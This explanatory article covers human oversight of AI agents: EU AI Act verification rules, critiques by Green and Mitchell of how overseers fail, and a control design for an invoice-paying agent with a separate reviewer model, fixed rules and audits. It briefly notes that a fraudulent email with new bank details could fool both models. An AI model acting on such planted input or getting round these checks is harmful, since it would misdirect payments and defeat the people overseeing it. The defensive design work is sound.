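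A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because a second officer who knows that a colleague has confirmed the match may just agree. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a face scan that unlocks a door. EU or national law can also waive it as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

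Most duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the invoice company could treat Article 14 as a useful checklist rather than an obligation.

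Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, criticised this kind of rule before the Act became law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the requirement then does harm by legitimising a faulty system. An agency can answer complaints by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. Both would go through democratic review before the system is used.

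Anthropic's test illustrates his concern. The people in it approved 86% of the dangerous commands, even though a permission prompt before every command would look like strong human oversight in a policy document.

Besides human oversight, the AI Act sets requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy and security, so a maker can't excuse a bad system by having a person oversee it. This answers part of the criticism, but a regulator could still accept an overseer who catches almost nothing, because Article 14 sets no minimum performance for overseers.

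Mitchell and colleagues agree that current oversight often fails, and add that long use of automation weakens the skills an overseer needs, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. But they blame the design of the systems and think that developers and employers can improve it. They recommend deliberate pauses at important moments, interfaces that help people keep track of what an agent is doing, rotation between tasks, and regular practice of the underlying work. Their position paper doesn't test whether these measures together help people catch more errors. Green's demand for evidence therefore applies to their proposals, and it should apply equally to an automated reviewer that replaces the person.

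### Who decides what in the invoice workflow

For the invoice company, these results favour giving people only a few decisions, where they can find information the software doesn't have. Fixed rules should handle whatever can be stated exactly, and a reviewer model should handle judgements that come up too often for a person to make.

| Step | Who or what decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice and propose a payment | The agent, which can't pay or edit supplier records | Invoices vary too much for fixed rules, and later steps check the result |
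| Compare the supplier, order number and amount with the order | A fixed rule | Each is an exact comparison |
| Reject a repeated invoice number from the same supplier | A rule in the payment database | It works even if two agents submit the bill at the same moment |
| Hold anything over $5,000, adding together a supplier's bills for the past 30 days | A fixed rule | A supplier can't avoid the limit by splitting a bill |
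| Judge whether the invoice looks genuine and the agent read it correctly | A reviewer model from another vendor, which receives the original invoice | No rule can list every oddity, and there are too many invoices for a person |
| Release or refuse a payment that a rule or the reviewer has held | An accountant | The accountant can phone the supplier or ask whoever placed the order |
| Accept new bank details | One clerk phones the number already on file, and another enters the change | The confirmation comes from outside the email |
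| Limit each day's payments to new accounts | The bank | It caps the loss if every other check fails |
| Audit completed payments | An auditor who approves none of them | Random checks can find what both the reviewer and the accountant missed |
| Change a rule, a limit or the reviewer's instructions | An engineer proposes it, and the finance manager approves it | Neither model can alter the checks on its work |

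The payment software releases a routine payment once every rule has passed and the reviewer has raised no flag, so the agent never approves its own proposal. The auditor checks the reviewer's verdicts, so the reviewer doesn't approve its own work either. Similarly, after a failure, a diagnostic assistant can suggest which step went wrong, but an engineer decides what to repair, and someone else approves the repair.

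A fraudster who emails new bank details for Ashdown may fool both models, but the agent can't save the new account. The clerk who phones Ashdown will learn that it hasn't changed banks. The clerk's screen should show only the phone number on file, so that nobody calls the one in the email.

The design of the accountant's screen should follow from the experiments. It should show the invoice and the order side by side, and reveal the reviewer's reasons only after the accountant has recorded a first decision. Refusing a payment should take one click, while releasing it should require a short note of what the accountant checked, since people avoid whichever answer takes more work. If the accountant doesn't respond within two days, the software should pass the case to a colleague, and never release the payment just because time has run out.

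The workload has to stay small enough for someone to read each case. At September's rate, the reviewer flags 65 payments a month. If the rules hold another 40, the accountant gets about five cases a day. Roughly a quarter of the reviewer's flags are real problems, which is often enough to keep the accountant interested. At 1,000 payments a day, the reviewer alone would send 65 cases a day, and the company would need more accountants or a reviewer with fewer false alarms.

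The company can measure how well the accountant is doing with Anthropic's method. Every so often, the auditor adds a fake bad invoice that the payment system can't pay, and records whether the accountant refuses it. If the accountant refuses 24 of 30, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 90%. A low rate might mean that the accountant is careless, but the company should first check whether the screen shows the information needed to spot the problem.

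A small company may not have enough staff for all these roles. If only two people work in finance, one can confirm bank details while the other enters them and releases held payments, and the owner can do the monthly audit. This arrangement is most likely to fail when one of the two finance staff is on holiday and the other does both jobs. Payments to new accounts should then wait, or the owner should approve them.
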